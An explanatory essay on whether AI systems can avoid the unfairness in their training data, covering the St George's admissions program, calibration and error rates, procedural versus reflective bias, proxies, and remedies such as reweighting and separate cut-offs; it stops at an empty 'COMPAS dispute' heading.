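# Can AI Systems Escape the Ethical Limits of the Data and Practices They Learn From?

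## How a machine that learns from past cases takes over their faults

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that judge people learn to do so from records. A lender's model learns from past loans, and a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text that people wrote. Such records reflect the unfairness of the people and institutions that produced them, and a system that follows them closely will usually reproduce it. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have all studied how far a system can do better, and by what means. An early and unusually well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a computer program took over the first round of student selection around 1980.

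### The St George's program

The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places, according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). Staff read the written applications, interviewed about a quarter of the applicants, and offered places to roughly 70% of those they interviewed. They therefore rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written application alone.

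Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, set out to automate that screening to save labour. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped to make the process fairer, because human selectors were inconsistent and a program would evaluate every applicant in the same way. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, wrote rules to imitate them, and kept adjusting the rules. In 1979 the school ran the program and the human selectors on the same applicants. By then, according to Lowry and Macpherson, the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

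IEEE Spectrum reports that figure as agreement "90 to 95 percent of the time", which is a different claim. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how often the program and the panel would have reached the same verdict on an applicant. On either reading, the number measured the program's resemblance to the panel and could not show whether the panel had chosen well.

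The panel had not chosen fairly. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the later official inquiry's findings, applicants lost 15 points for having a non-European name and, on average, three points for being a woman.

A lecturer at the school, Joe Collier, saw the penalties at work in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes asking the administrator to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, which produced a score of 19. He then asked for the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score became 37. Low scores were good ones here: the first version of the applicant would have got an interview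 and the second a rejection. The gap of 18 points is exactly the inquiry's 15 and three added together. (IEEE Spectrum writes of points taken off a score. On Collier's evidence the program added them, as penalties.)

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and within days a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, as Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988) records. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

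Nobody acted for four years, partly because St George's looked good beside its neighbours. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Clearing, the late round that fills leftover places once exam results are out, also helped to hide the problem. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of the non-Caucasian students who got in did so through clearing, against 11% of Caucasian students. Because good exam results got many non-Caucasian applicants in this way, the student body showed little sign of what the sift was doing. The clearing figures also suggest that the school had evidence against its own selectors, since some applicants whom the sift had undervalued went on to earn the grades. The program made no use of that evidence because Franglen had tuned it to match the panel's gradings.

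A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and, Collier writes, saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that a later internal review noticed the rules about name and birthplace. Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only marginal effects. According to Younge, however, the school said that nobody raised the racial element in any review. Franglen was probably right about where the rules came from. Lowry and Macpherson say much the same in their editorial, but they do so to condemn the school. They write that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" what the selectors already did.

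According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), which cites the inquiry's report directly, an employee at St George's put in negative weightings for "female" and "non-Caucasian" so that the program's decisions would resemble the earlier human ones. Later writers often present this as a case of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for example, describes the old admission files as training data that showed the program which characteristics went with admission. That slightly overstates the technology of the time, since Franglen did by hand what a learning algorithm now does automatically. A weighting that a person typed in is easier to find than a learned one. Collier needed only to change two entries on a screen, a test that nobody could have run on the human panel.

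### Learning from labelled cases

Supervised learning automates the kind of work Franglen did. A developer starts with past cases, say ten thousand old applications. For each case, the developer records features, which are facts that will also be available about new applicants, such as exam grades and age. Each case also has a label, the recorded answer that the system is to predict, such as "invited to interview" or "repaid the loan". An algorithm then searches for a formula that turns the features into scores as close as possible to the labels. The school uses this formula to score new applications and interviews the applicants who score above a threshold.

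The trouble comes from how "as close as possible" is defined. The label *y* is 1 for a past applicant whom the selectors invited and 0 for one they turned down, and *r*(*x*) is the score for someone with features *x*. A standard method chooses the *r* that minimizes the sum of (*r*(*x*) − *y*)² over all the past cases. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, shows that the ideal score for a person is the average label among people with the same features. In the school's case, that is the share of applicants with those features whom the selectors invited.

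Suppose the selectors used to invite 40 of every 100 men with certain grades, and 25 of every 100 women with the same grades. The scores with the lowest squared error are then 0.40 for these men and 0.25 for these women. A developer might prefer to give the women 0.40 as well. For 100 women, a score of 0.25 produces a total squared error of 25 × 0.75² + 75 × 0.25² = 18.75, while a score of 0.40 produces 25 × 0.60² + 75 × 0.40² = 21. Because the equal score has the larger error, training moves the formula away from it. The calculation doesn't take into account why the selectors invited fewer women, so training favors scores that match the record even if the record is unfair.

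The threshold can then widen the gap that the selectors produced. With a cut-off at 0.30, the system would invite all of these men and none of the women.

Deleting the column for sex, the obvious remedy, is often weak because other features can stand in for it. In the textbook's example, a visit to Pinterest was, at the time of writing, only slightly more likely to come from a woman, but many such slight signals in a browsing history together let a model predict a person's gender quite well. A neutral-looking trait that stands in for a forbidden one is called a proxy. At St George's, a person had to think of using surname and birthplace as proxies for race, but a learning algorithm will find proxies without being told to if they improve the fit.

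What the label records also matters a good deal. The St George's label was in effect a human judgement, so a "correct" prediction was one that matched what the selectors would have done. "Repaid the loan" records an event instead, and so seems safer. Many labels fall between the two. The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives the example of a firm that scores job applicants on their college grades and an interview, using a formula fitted to the performance ratings of earlier employees. The formula is not given the applicant's group, but it still selects one group more often because the other group's past ratings were lower. Managers may have underrated those employees, or the employees may really have performed worse, because the workplace was hostile to them or because they had come from poorer schools. The data do not show which explanation is right, and the formula would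 be the same in each case.

The textbook generalises from examples like this. The link between smoking and cancer is a pattern worth learning, while the idea that girls like pink is a stereotype. An algorithm cannot reliably tell one from the other, since what separates them is a matter of social norms and moral judgement. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on American employment law, adds that the resulting discrimination is almost always a by-product that programmers did not intend, which makes its source hard to identify and to explain to a court.

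Language models learn in a similar way, though nobody needs to label their first examples. In pretraining, the developer gives the model an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the model so that the piece that actually came next becomes more probable. A model that does this well has picked up grammar and a great many facts, along with the associations that writers make between, say, occupations and sexes. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on sample answers, then have it produce its own and reinforce those that rate well with people, with another model that applies written guidelines, or on an automatic check where the subject allows one. Pretraining thus rewards agreement with what people wrote, and post-training rewards agreement with what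 developers and raters approve of. Post-training can therefore counteract some of what the model learned in pretraining, which was not possible for the St George's program, but somebody still has to choose the standard for judging answers.

### Base rates, errors and calibration

Arguments about whether a scoring system is fair usually concern protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts decisions. These arguments often use the same few simple quantities. The table gives invented counts for a lender that scores two groups of 200 people, approves everyone who scores 80% and refuses everyone who scores 20%. The example assumes that someone knows how each loan would have turned out, but a real lender rarely knows this for the people it refuses.

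| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 80%, approved, would repay | 80 | 32 |
| Score 80%, approved, would not repay | 20 | 8 |
| Score 20%, refused, would repay | 20 | 32 |
| Score 20%, refused, would not repay | 80 | 128 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted property, which here is repaying. In group A it is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and in group B it is 64 out of 200, or 32%.

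The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly classifies as having it. In group A, 100 people would not repay and the lender approves 20 of them, so the rate is 20%. In group B it is 8 out of 136, about 6%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the system wrongly classifies as lacking it. It is 20 out of 100 in group A and 32 out of 64 in group B, so half of the people in group B who would have repaid get no loan.

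The denominators are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* at one point defines the false positive rate by dividing by everyone *predicted* to have the trait. With the counts above, that would give 20 out of 100 and 8 out of 40, which is 20% for both groups. It also matters which outcome counts as "positive". Here a false positive benefits the borrower, whereas with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending, it means someone is wrongly marked as dangerous.

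A score is calibrated if, in each group, it matches the share of people who turn out positive, so that 70% of those given a score of 70% do. The lender's score is calibrated, because four in five people with a score of 80% would repay in both group A (80 of 100) and group B (32 of 40), and one in five people with a score of 20% would repay in either group. So a score can mean the same thing for both groups while creditworthy people in one are refused two and a half times as often as in the other.

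Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores even when no one aims for calibration. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained to predict income from American census survey data for California, Texas and Florida gave scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This is expected if the best score is the average label among similar people. But calibration ties a score only to the label. If the label were "a loan officer approved this person" instead of "repaid", a perfectly calibrated score would match how often loan officers approved people with that score, not how often those people repaid. The textbook therefore treats calibration as a reason to expect that models will, by default, reproduce the disparities in their data.

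A learned system need not be as unfair as the people it replaces. The same textbook cites 2002 research by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn, in which automated loan underwriting was both more accurate and less racially unequal than human underwriting. At St George's, however, the correction came from outside the program, from a lecturer who knew what to look for and a law that made the 18 points illegal. Developers can't always fix the files first, because, as Barocas and Selbst write, there is often no obvious way to adjust data shaped by past discrimination. Better engineering may remove unfairness that comes from a system's own procedure, but the unfairness at St George's came from the practice that the program accurately copied.

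## Procedural bias and reflective bias

The program at St George's was unfair to women and to applicants with non-European names because it copied the selectors well, whereas other systems are unfair to a group because they work badly for it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the difference with two imagined colleagues. One trains a model on patient records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then improves. The other trains a model to predict from CVs how suitable applicants are for a technician's job, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and it scores women lower. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model's behaviour does not change, because he has only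 given it more examples of how the raters treat women.

The heart-attack model had a procedural bias, which is unfairness a system's own procedure adds, for example by treating similar cases differently or working less accurately for one group. The hiring model had a reflective bias, which is unfairness a system passes on by accurately reflecting unjust facts or biased human judgments in its data.

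These terms are a working distinction, not established vocabulary. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) comes close to it, arguing that procedural criteria of fairness do not adjust for biased data, so a procedure can satisfy them and still reflect an unfair distribution. However, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts historical discrimination in training data as a source of "procedural bias", which would put the hiring model and the heart-attack model in the same class.

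### Two tests

Bias is procedural if the developer could remove the unfairness by processing the same data better or sampling people properly, and reflective if the unfairness would remain even with a perfect fit to the data.

"Perfect fit" needs a definition, since a model can match every case it trained on and still fail on everyone else. Take all the people on whom the system will be used, and suppose someone recorded their labels in the same way as in the training data. Let *r**(*x*) be the share of positive labels among those with features *x*, which is the ideal score by the squared-error measure. The score that a real system gives, *r*(*x*), then splits into two parts:

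*r*(*x*) = *r**(*x*) + [*r*(*x*) − *r**(*x*)]

Unfairness that is already in *r** is reflective, and unfairness that comes from the part in brackets is procedural. In the earlier example of men and women with the same grades, *r** is 0.40 for the men and 0.25 for the women. Suppose the files contained so few women that the model gave them 0.15 instead. The gap between the sexes would then be 0.25, of which 0.10 is procedural and 0.15 is reflective. More files on women would raise their score only to 0.25.

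The school can also add unfairness through how it uses the scores, as it did when the cut-off at 0.30 shut out all of these women. A lottery that gave each applicant a chance equal to their score would invite 40% of the men and 25% of the women. That is the same gap as in the selectors' own decisions, so any larger gap comes from the cut-off.

The arithmetic splits a disparity but does not show that it is unfair. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives the example of hospital data with more prostate cancer among men than among women, a difference that nobody needs to correct. Someone has to judge a difference unfair before either test is useful.

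Procedural bias can arise even when nothing is wrong with the data. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses this case to dispute a remark by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". The list of names was correct, and the bias came from using it in alphabetical order. A random order would still have delayed some pupils, but it would not have concentrated the delay on one ethnic group.

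Learning algorithms add bias in a less visible way when they optimise the average result. Suppose a symptom indicates illness in 900 patients and health in another 100. The best single rule for everybody is right about all of the 900 and wrong about all of the 100, so its accuracy is 90%. A model that also uses the patient's type gets everyone right from the same records. Stinson describes a similar result for k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising their distances from the cluster centres. Given one large, spread-out group and a small group far away, k-means with two clusters can put both centres inside the large group. Researchers got one cluster for each group by changing the quantity to be minimised.

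A real system can have both biases at once. When Britain cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had given. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the algorithm could not award one there, however good the pupil. Stinson blames the model, because the record of past results was complete. That seems right for a gifted pupil at a weak school, because a different model could have given more weight to the pupil's own work. But such a model might still have predicted lower average grades for poorer schools if their pupils had really done worse in the past, and that bias would be reflective.

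The experiments in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) try to separate the two sources of bias. The researchers compared procedurally unfair models trained on unbiased data with procedurally fair models trained on biased data. They conclude that both the procedure and the data produced unfair outcomes, and that the procedure mattered more. However, this ranking is weak evidence about systems in use, because the researchers trained the unfair models to be unfair, and the size of the effect presumably depends on how unfair they made them.

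### A biased record and an accurate record of an unjust world

Reflective bias can come from biased records or from accurate records of an unjust world. A biased record misdescribes one group more than another, as when a prejudiced manager marks down good work by women. An accurate record can still show differences that injustice caused. If employers kept a group out of well-paid jobs, a lender's files will correctly show that its members earn less.

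Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, draw nearly the same line, using a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. If racism at the university holds some students back, the data will correctly show that they succeed less often. If the measure of success includes informal judgments by staff, the data may show a difference even where the students did equally well. Decisions based on those judgments can then create an inequality that was not there before. (Fazelpour and Danks also count unrepresentative samples among the faults of data collection. The tests above class these as procedural, since proper sampling removes them.)

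The remedies differ as well. Two firms might each rate 60% of their men and 40% of their women "good". At the first, the women did as well as the men, but the manager marked down a third of the good ones. At the second, the ratings are correct, and fewer women did well because senior staff kept them out of the training that men received. The first firm needs a better measure, such as a count of finished work by someone who doesn't know whose work it is, which would give 60% for both groups. The same count at the second firm would still give 60% and 40%, so that firm has to train the women or change what it does with a correct score. If the firms swapped remedies, the first would send women on courses they don't need, and the second would raise women's ratings without training them.

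Suresh and Guttag explain in general terms why the hiring colleague's extra data could not help. New cases are measured the same way as the old ones, so they repeat any fault in the measurement, and they also reflect any fault in the world. A developer can address bad measurement by changing how people choose and record the features and labels, and can address a harmful pattern in the world by deliberately over- or under-sampling some cases so that the data no longer show it. Fazelpour and Danks think the proper response to deeply entrenched bias is often to fix the real-world problem instead.

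### Other ways of dividing up bias

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, contains the oldest of the well-known classifications of bias. They call a system biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly, and they sort bias by its source. Pre-existing bias was in society, or in the designers, before the system existed. Technical bias comes from technical limits and design decisions. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for instance when written instructions reach users who cannot read.

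Pre-existing bias is mostly reflective and technical bias mostly procedural, but the categories match only loosely. Stinson tests the scheme on Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Smartphones were more common in richer districts, so those districts sent in more reports. Stinson finds it hard to say whether this bias was pre-existing (unequal wealth), technical (only some phones would do) or emergent (the designers misjudged who would take part). The bias is easier to classify by its remedy. If the city had measured all its roads equally, say from its own vehicles, the skew would have disappeared, so the bias was procedural, whatever its origin.

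Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm across the stages of building a system. The table lists these sources alongside the terms "procedural bias" and "reflective bias".

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Perfectly measured and sampled data still lead to harm, because of how the world is or was | Reflective, mainly an accurate record |
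| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, often a worse one for some groups | Reflective, a biased record |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few people of some kind | Procedural |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same facts mean different things | Procedural |
| Learning bias | A choice in training, such as making the model more compact, costs rare cases the most | Procedural |
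| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people on whom the system will be used | Lets procedural bias go unnoticed |
| Deployment bias | People use the output for a purpose the model does not suit, such as setting sentences with a score for reoffending | Neither: it lies in the use |

The match is imperfect even here. Suresh and Guttag's example of historical bias is a language tool that learns from published text to associate nurses with women. Such text is partly an accurate record of who works as a nurse and partly biased by writers' stereotypes.

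Fazelpour and Danks define bias more abstractly, as any systematic deviation from a norm. Predictions can deviate from the statistics of past cases, from a moral standard, or from both. In their terms, a system with only reflective bias is morally biased but not statistically biased.

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, object to such neutral definitions. They accept that specifying which bias one means is helpful, and they list several senses in current use: skewed data, skewed design, and the use of a system in a setting it was not made for. But if "bias" is any deviation from any standard, no system can be free of it, and a company can treat demands for unbiased algorithms as logically impossible to meet. They argue that the public is usually asking for an end to prejudice and injustice.

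Their worry also applies to the distinction drawn here, even though it reserves "bias" for unfairness. A lender could announce that its model has no procedural bias and treat the matter as closed. Stinson helps to answer this worry by separating the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson notes in *Algorithmic Bias* that programs often inherit social patterns without any deliberate effort by programmers. The people who chose to rely on a record may still be to blame if they knew, or should have known, what was in it.

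### Faces, arrests and an advertisement

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs did far worse on darker-skinned women, and Stinson puts the difference in accuracy between Black women and white men at an order of magnitude. Standard tests had not revealed this gap. According to Suresh and Guttag, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common test set and 4.4% in another. On the second set, a program that failed on half of these women and got every other face right would have scored 97.8%.

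LeCun's remark about biased data concerned a related face program, which had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Waters and Honenberger trace the failures that Buolamwini and Gebru found to both unbalanced data and algorithms that did not account for the imbalance. On either account the bias was procedural, because nothing about the women's faces put them at a disadvantage that a perfect classifier would have had to reproduce. Stinson connects the narrow datasets to a lack of diversity in computer science departments and to unequal research opportunities around the world, so injustice can also cause procedural bias. Buolamwini and Gebru's results describe products from 2018. Suresh and Guttag report that by 2021 developers had tested other algorithms on more balanced sets of faces, which encouraged them to build models that work well across groups.

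Arrest records are harder to classify. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts commit an offence in a year, and that the police arrest 60 of those offenders in the first district and 30 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will estimate the risk of arrest at 6% and 3%, and more records from the same police will only confirm those figures, so the bias is reflective. Whether the records themselves are biased depends on what people take them to show. They are a biased measure of crime because they make offending look twice as common in the first district. But they count arrests accurately, so someone planning how many defence lawyers each district needs could use them as they stand, even though the policing is unjust.

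Researchers disagree about this case for the same reason. Suresh and Guttag treat arrests as an inaccurate measure of crime, especially where the police patrol more. Stinson calls the problem a subtle selection bias, because people with convictions are not a random sample of people who commit crimes. Developers normally correct selection bias by adding the missing cases, but here those are offenders whom nobody caught, so a developer would need a different source of information.

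Waters and Honenberger recommend a sequence of checks for American data in which African Americans have higher recorded rates of reoffending than white people. The developer looks first for sampling faults, then for recording errors, and corrects any that turn up. If there are none, the developer should conclude that the inequality is real, ask whether it is fair, and take care that decisions based on the model don't perpetuate it. The order is sensible, but part of a recorded gap may come from policing and part from real differences in offending that poverty or exclusion produced, and a total count of arrests does not show how much comes from each.

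In the last case, no one is misdescribed. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) studied an online advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser meant it to reach men and women alike, but more men saw it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lambrecht and Tucker attributed this to other advertisers, who valued women more as consumers and outbid it for them. If the careers advertiser offers 50 cents for any viewer, and rivals offer 40 cents for a man and 60 for a woman, only men will see the advertisement.

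This skew is not procedural bias if "processing the same data better" means doing the system's existing task better. The auction's task was to sell each view to the highest bidder, and it did that correctly. The platform could have removed the skew without changing any bids by reserving an equal share of views for each sex. But counting that as better processing would make the test much less useful, because a developer can nearly always add a rule that equalises the result, so nearly all bias would be procedural.

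The skew would therefore remain even if the fit were perfect, so it is not procedural. It is not clearly reflective either, because shops probably do women no injustice by competing for their attention. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom the encyclopedia cites, still finds the result unfair and wants the law to address unequal access to valuable opportunities. If Kim is right, a correct procedure and facts that are not unjust in themselves can produce an unfair outcome, and the two categories do not cover every case.

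### When the label is part of the procedure

Both tests take the label as given, but a person chose it. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and its developer uses the cost of past care as the label. The resulting unfairness would remain even if the model predicted cost perfectly, but a better label would remove it. One could call this unfairness reflective, because the model mirrors its data, or procedural, because choosing a label is part of building the model. Choosing the features and the people on whom the system will be used raises the same difficulty. The distinction is clear only once these choices have been made. Unfairness that enters with the label counts as reflective here, because improving the model's fit to that label cannot remove it, but a developer who picks a bad label is no less responsible for the result.

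The philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach argue that relying on an algorithm is itself procedurally unjust where there is structural injustice, meaning disadvantage that many social processes produce together. They reason that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and that an algorithm used on its own has too crude a model of which cases are alike. Two applicants with the same grades, one from a well-funded school and one from a failing school, are alike in the data but arguably not in what they have achieved. On this view, a system that follows its data perfectly could still be procedurally unfair. The tests above count people as alike if their recorded features are the same, which makes the tests easier to apply but leaves open whether the record includes the features that matter.

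### Values in every learner

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that algorithms that affect real people cannot be free of values, even in principle, however disinterested their engineers are. The argument starts from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. For example, any number of formulas can fit the records of past applicants with marks of 60 and 80 but give different predictions for an applicant with a mark of 70. To choose among them, a learning algorithm needs a further assumption, such as a preference for simple formulas. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias, and having one is not unfair.

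Defenders of a value-free ideal accept all this but hold that the extra assumptions should serve only "epistemic" values (those that aim at truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity), not social or moral ones. Johnson gives two arguments against this view, both from feminist philosophy of science.

One objection, from Helen Longino, is that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic from non-epistemic values. When American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women, because the trials had not considered average differences in metabolism between them. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Treating all patients alike was simpler, but it meant using men as the standard. A defender of the distinction could reply that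 the trials were simply inaccurate, which is an epistemic failing. But that reply doesn't settle how accurate the trials needed to be, or for which patients.

The other argument, from inductive risk, concerns that point. Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that how sure we must be before we accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Johnson's example, a program that detects human shapes with 70% accuracy is accurate enough to switch on office lights, but one that steers a car must be nearly perfect.

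The formula for training contains a judgement of this kind. Squared error penalises a score that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Suppose the school decides that errors on applicants whom the selectors invited should count three times as much. For 100 women with the given grades, the best score *r* now minimises 3 × 25 × (1 − *r*)² + 75 × *r*², so it rises from 0.25 to 0.50. For the men, it rises from 0.40 to 0.67. With a cut-off at 0.30, the women now get interviews, although the files are the same.

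Only the original scores match how often the selectors invited such people, which suggests a fallback for defenders of the value-free ideal. The system would state probabilities, and people would decide what to do about them. Rudner had already objected that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Defenders reply that a program only reports a degree of confidence and doesn't accept any hypothesis. Johnson grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it does little to save the ideal, because most programs go on to classify people or help decide about them, and Longino's argument still applies to the methods that produced the probabilities.

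The fallback is enough to give "no procedural bias" a meaning. Once people have fixed the label, the features, the population and the measure of error, a system without procedural bias adds no unfairness of its own. Its scores equal *r** for members of every group, and the step that turns them into decisions does not widen the gaps between groups. This is an idealisation that real systems only approach. Even a system that reached it would not be neutral, because its scores would still depend on those four human choices and on the record. According to Johnson, a program that abandons the patterns of an unjust society will also fail to predict that society well, so anyone who adopts a program has to decide whether it should inherit those patterns or abandon them.

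## What reducing procedural bias can achieve

Standard ways to reduce procedural bias include deleting the protected trait from the data, sampling every group adequately, giving some cases more weight, adjusting scores separately for each group, and moving the cut-off at which a score becomes a decision. These methods correct different faults, and some interfere with each other.

### Deleting the protected trait

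To delete a trait, the developer removes the column for race or sex and trains the model as before. The model then gives the same score to any two people whose other recorded features are identical. But much of the gap between groups usually remains, because other features act as proxies for the deleted trait.

Postcode is the usual example of a proxy for group membership. Suppose a lender's records show that 80% of group A and 60% of group B repaid their loans. The groups are equally large, but 90% of A lives in the north of a city and 90% of B lives in the south. A model that uses only the group scores members of A at 80% and members of B at 60%. If the developer replaces the group with the postcode, the model scores northerners at 78% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60) and southerners at 62%. The average score is then about 76% in A and 64% in B, so the gap shrinks only from 20 points to about 13,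 and adding other features that differ between the groups can restore the rest. With a cut-off at 70%, the lender approves 90% of A and 10% of B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in hiring, loosely based on a real one. An algorithm predicts which applicants will succeed as software engineers. It has no information about sex, but it marks down applicants from five women's colleges because graduates of those colleges did badly in the job in the past.

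Deletion can even add a procedural bias. COMPAS, the tool for scoring the risk of reoffending, gave the same "high risk" label to men and women in Broward County, Florida. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, 61.2% of the men with that label reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. A judge who assumed the label meant the same risk for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk compared with the men's. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

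### What makes a trait a proxy

If the law forbids a lender or employer to use race or sex, should it also forbid them to use an applicant's postcode or college? That depends on what makes a neutral trait a proxy for a protected one, and the encyclopedia describes several competing accounts.

On the simplest account, a trait is a proxy if it correlates strongly with the protected one, but a correlation can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are women, and 20 of those women, but no men, went to the five colleges. Everyone from those colleges is a woman, but 380 of the 400 women went elsewhere. The same asymmetry arose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a United States Supreme Court case about a state that preferred veterans for civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but non-veterans included plenty of both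 sexes, which was part of the reason the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz instead define a proxy as a trait that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. The names of the women's colleges would be proxies for sex if those colleges teach computer science as well as others do and their names predict failure only because sex does. This definition closes an obvious loophole, but it would not count a postcode as a proxy for race, because a postcode also reflects wealth and income, which affect repayment themselves.

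On Deborah Hellman's account, by contrast, postcodes are a proxy for race in America. She holds that a trait is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past injustice against the protected group, and housing discrimination is part of the reason postcodes track race. Gabbrielle Johnson goes further and argues that a proxy need not correlate with the protected trait at all. On another account, which American law sometimes follows, whether a trait is a proxy depends on intention. In *Feeney*, the Court found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted the preference to exclude women. That test suits machine learning poorly, because a harmful feature can enter the formula without anyone choosing it.

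Given the same data and model, a developer who follows Prince and Schwarcz can therefore keep the postcode, while one who follows Hellman has reason to drop it. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can separate a protected trait from its correlates. If society steers men into mathematics and women away from it, being likely to study mathematics is part of being a man in that society, and a hiring model that rewards a mathematics degree is not really blind to sex. Naftali Weinberger replies that one can still study discrimination causally by looking at the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker responds to. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, though, fully deleting a protected trait from the data would remove most of what an employer wants to know.

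### Samples, weights, scores and cut-offs

Better sampling helps in cases like the heart-attack model, where the data included too few women. The encyclopedia distinguishes between two goals that people often confuse. A sample can match the population, or it can include enough people from each group for the model to be equally reliable for all of them. If 90% of a lender's customers belong to group A and 10% to group B, a representative sample of 1,000 has 900 people from A and 100 from B. If the true repayment rate is 50% in each group, the typical sampling error is under two percentage points for A and about five for B. Equal reliability would require about as many people from B as from A, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

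Adding more training data may not be enough. Some researchers traced the poor performance of face-analysis programs on women partly to training on photographs of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women do, so the programs learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female and made errors on ordinary women. Adding more photographs of actresses would not have corrected this.

When collecting new cases is too slow or costly, a developer can reweight the old ones. Say half of all applicants are women, but they make up only 20 of 100 files. Each woman's file gets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and each man's a weight of 50/80 = 0.625, and training multiplies each person's error by that weight. Suppose 80% of the women and 60% of the men in the files did well, and the formula has no feature that distinguishes the sexes. Without weights it predicts 64% for everyone, and with them 70%,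 which is the right average for the applicants the firm will actually see. The weights add no information, however. The model still has only 20 women to learn from, and if three of them happen to be unusual, their peculiarities now count two and a half times as much. (Developers also use weights to break the link between group and label in the data, which deliberately changes outcomes and does not just repair the sample.)

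Calibration corrects scores that mean different things for different groups. The developer takes cases the model did not train on, sorts them by group and score, and compares each score with how often the predicted outcome occurred. Suppose that among people given a 70% chance of repaying a loan, 70 in 100 repay in group A but 84 in 100 repay in group B. The developer changes group B's 70% scores to 84%, and a lender with a cut-off of 75% now approves those applicants. The lender has to know each applicant's group to apply this correction, so the method conflicts with deletion. It may also break the law, since according to the encyclopedia, using race or sex to predict things like repayment is illegal in most contexts.

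The remaining method leaves the scores unchanged and sets a different cut-off for each group so that their error rates match. For example, the lender in the first section's table refused 20% of the creditworthy people in group A and 50% of those in group B. To lower B's rate to 20%, it could also approve 60% of B's low-scoring applicants, chosen at random. This would give loans to about 19 more people who would repay, but also to about 77 who would not. B's false positive rate would rise from 6% to 62%, compared with 20% in A. To equalise both error rates, the lender would have to reject about a third of A's high scorers at random and approve about one in twelve of B's low scorers.

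Separate cut-offs can compensate for scores that are less informative about one group, although improving the model would be a better remedy. In this example the scores were equally trustworthy for both groups, so a lender that used separate cut-offs would not be correcting a fault in its procedure. Much of the dispute about COMPAS concerned whether unequal error rates of this kind are a fault.

### The COMPAS dispute

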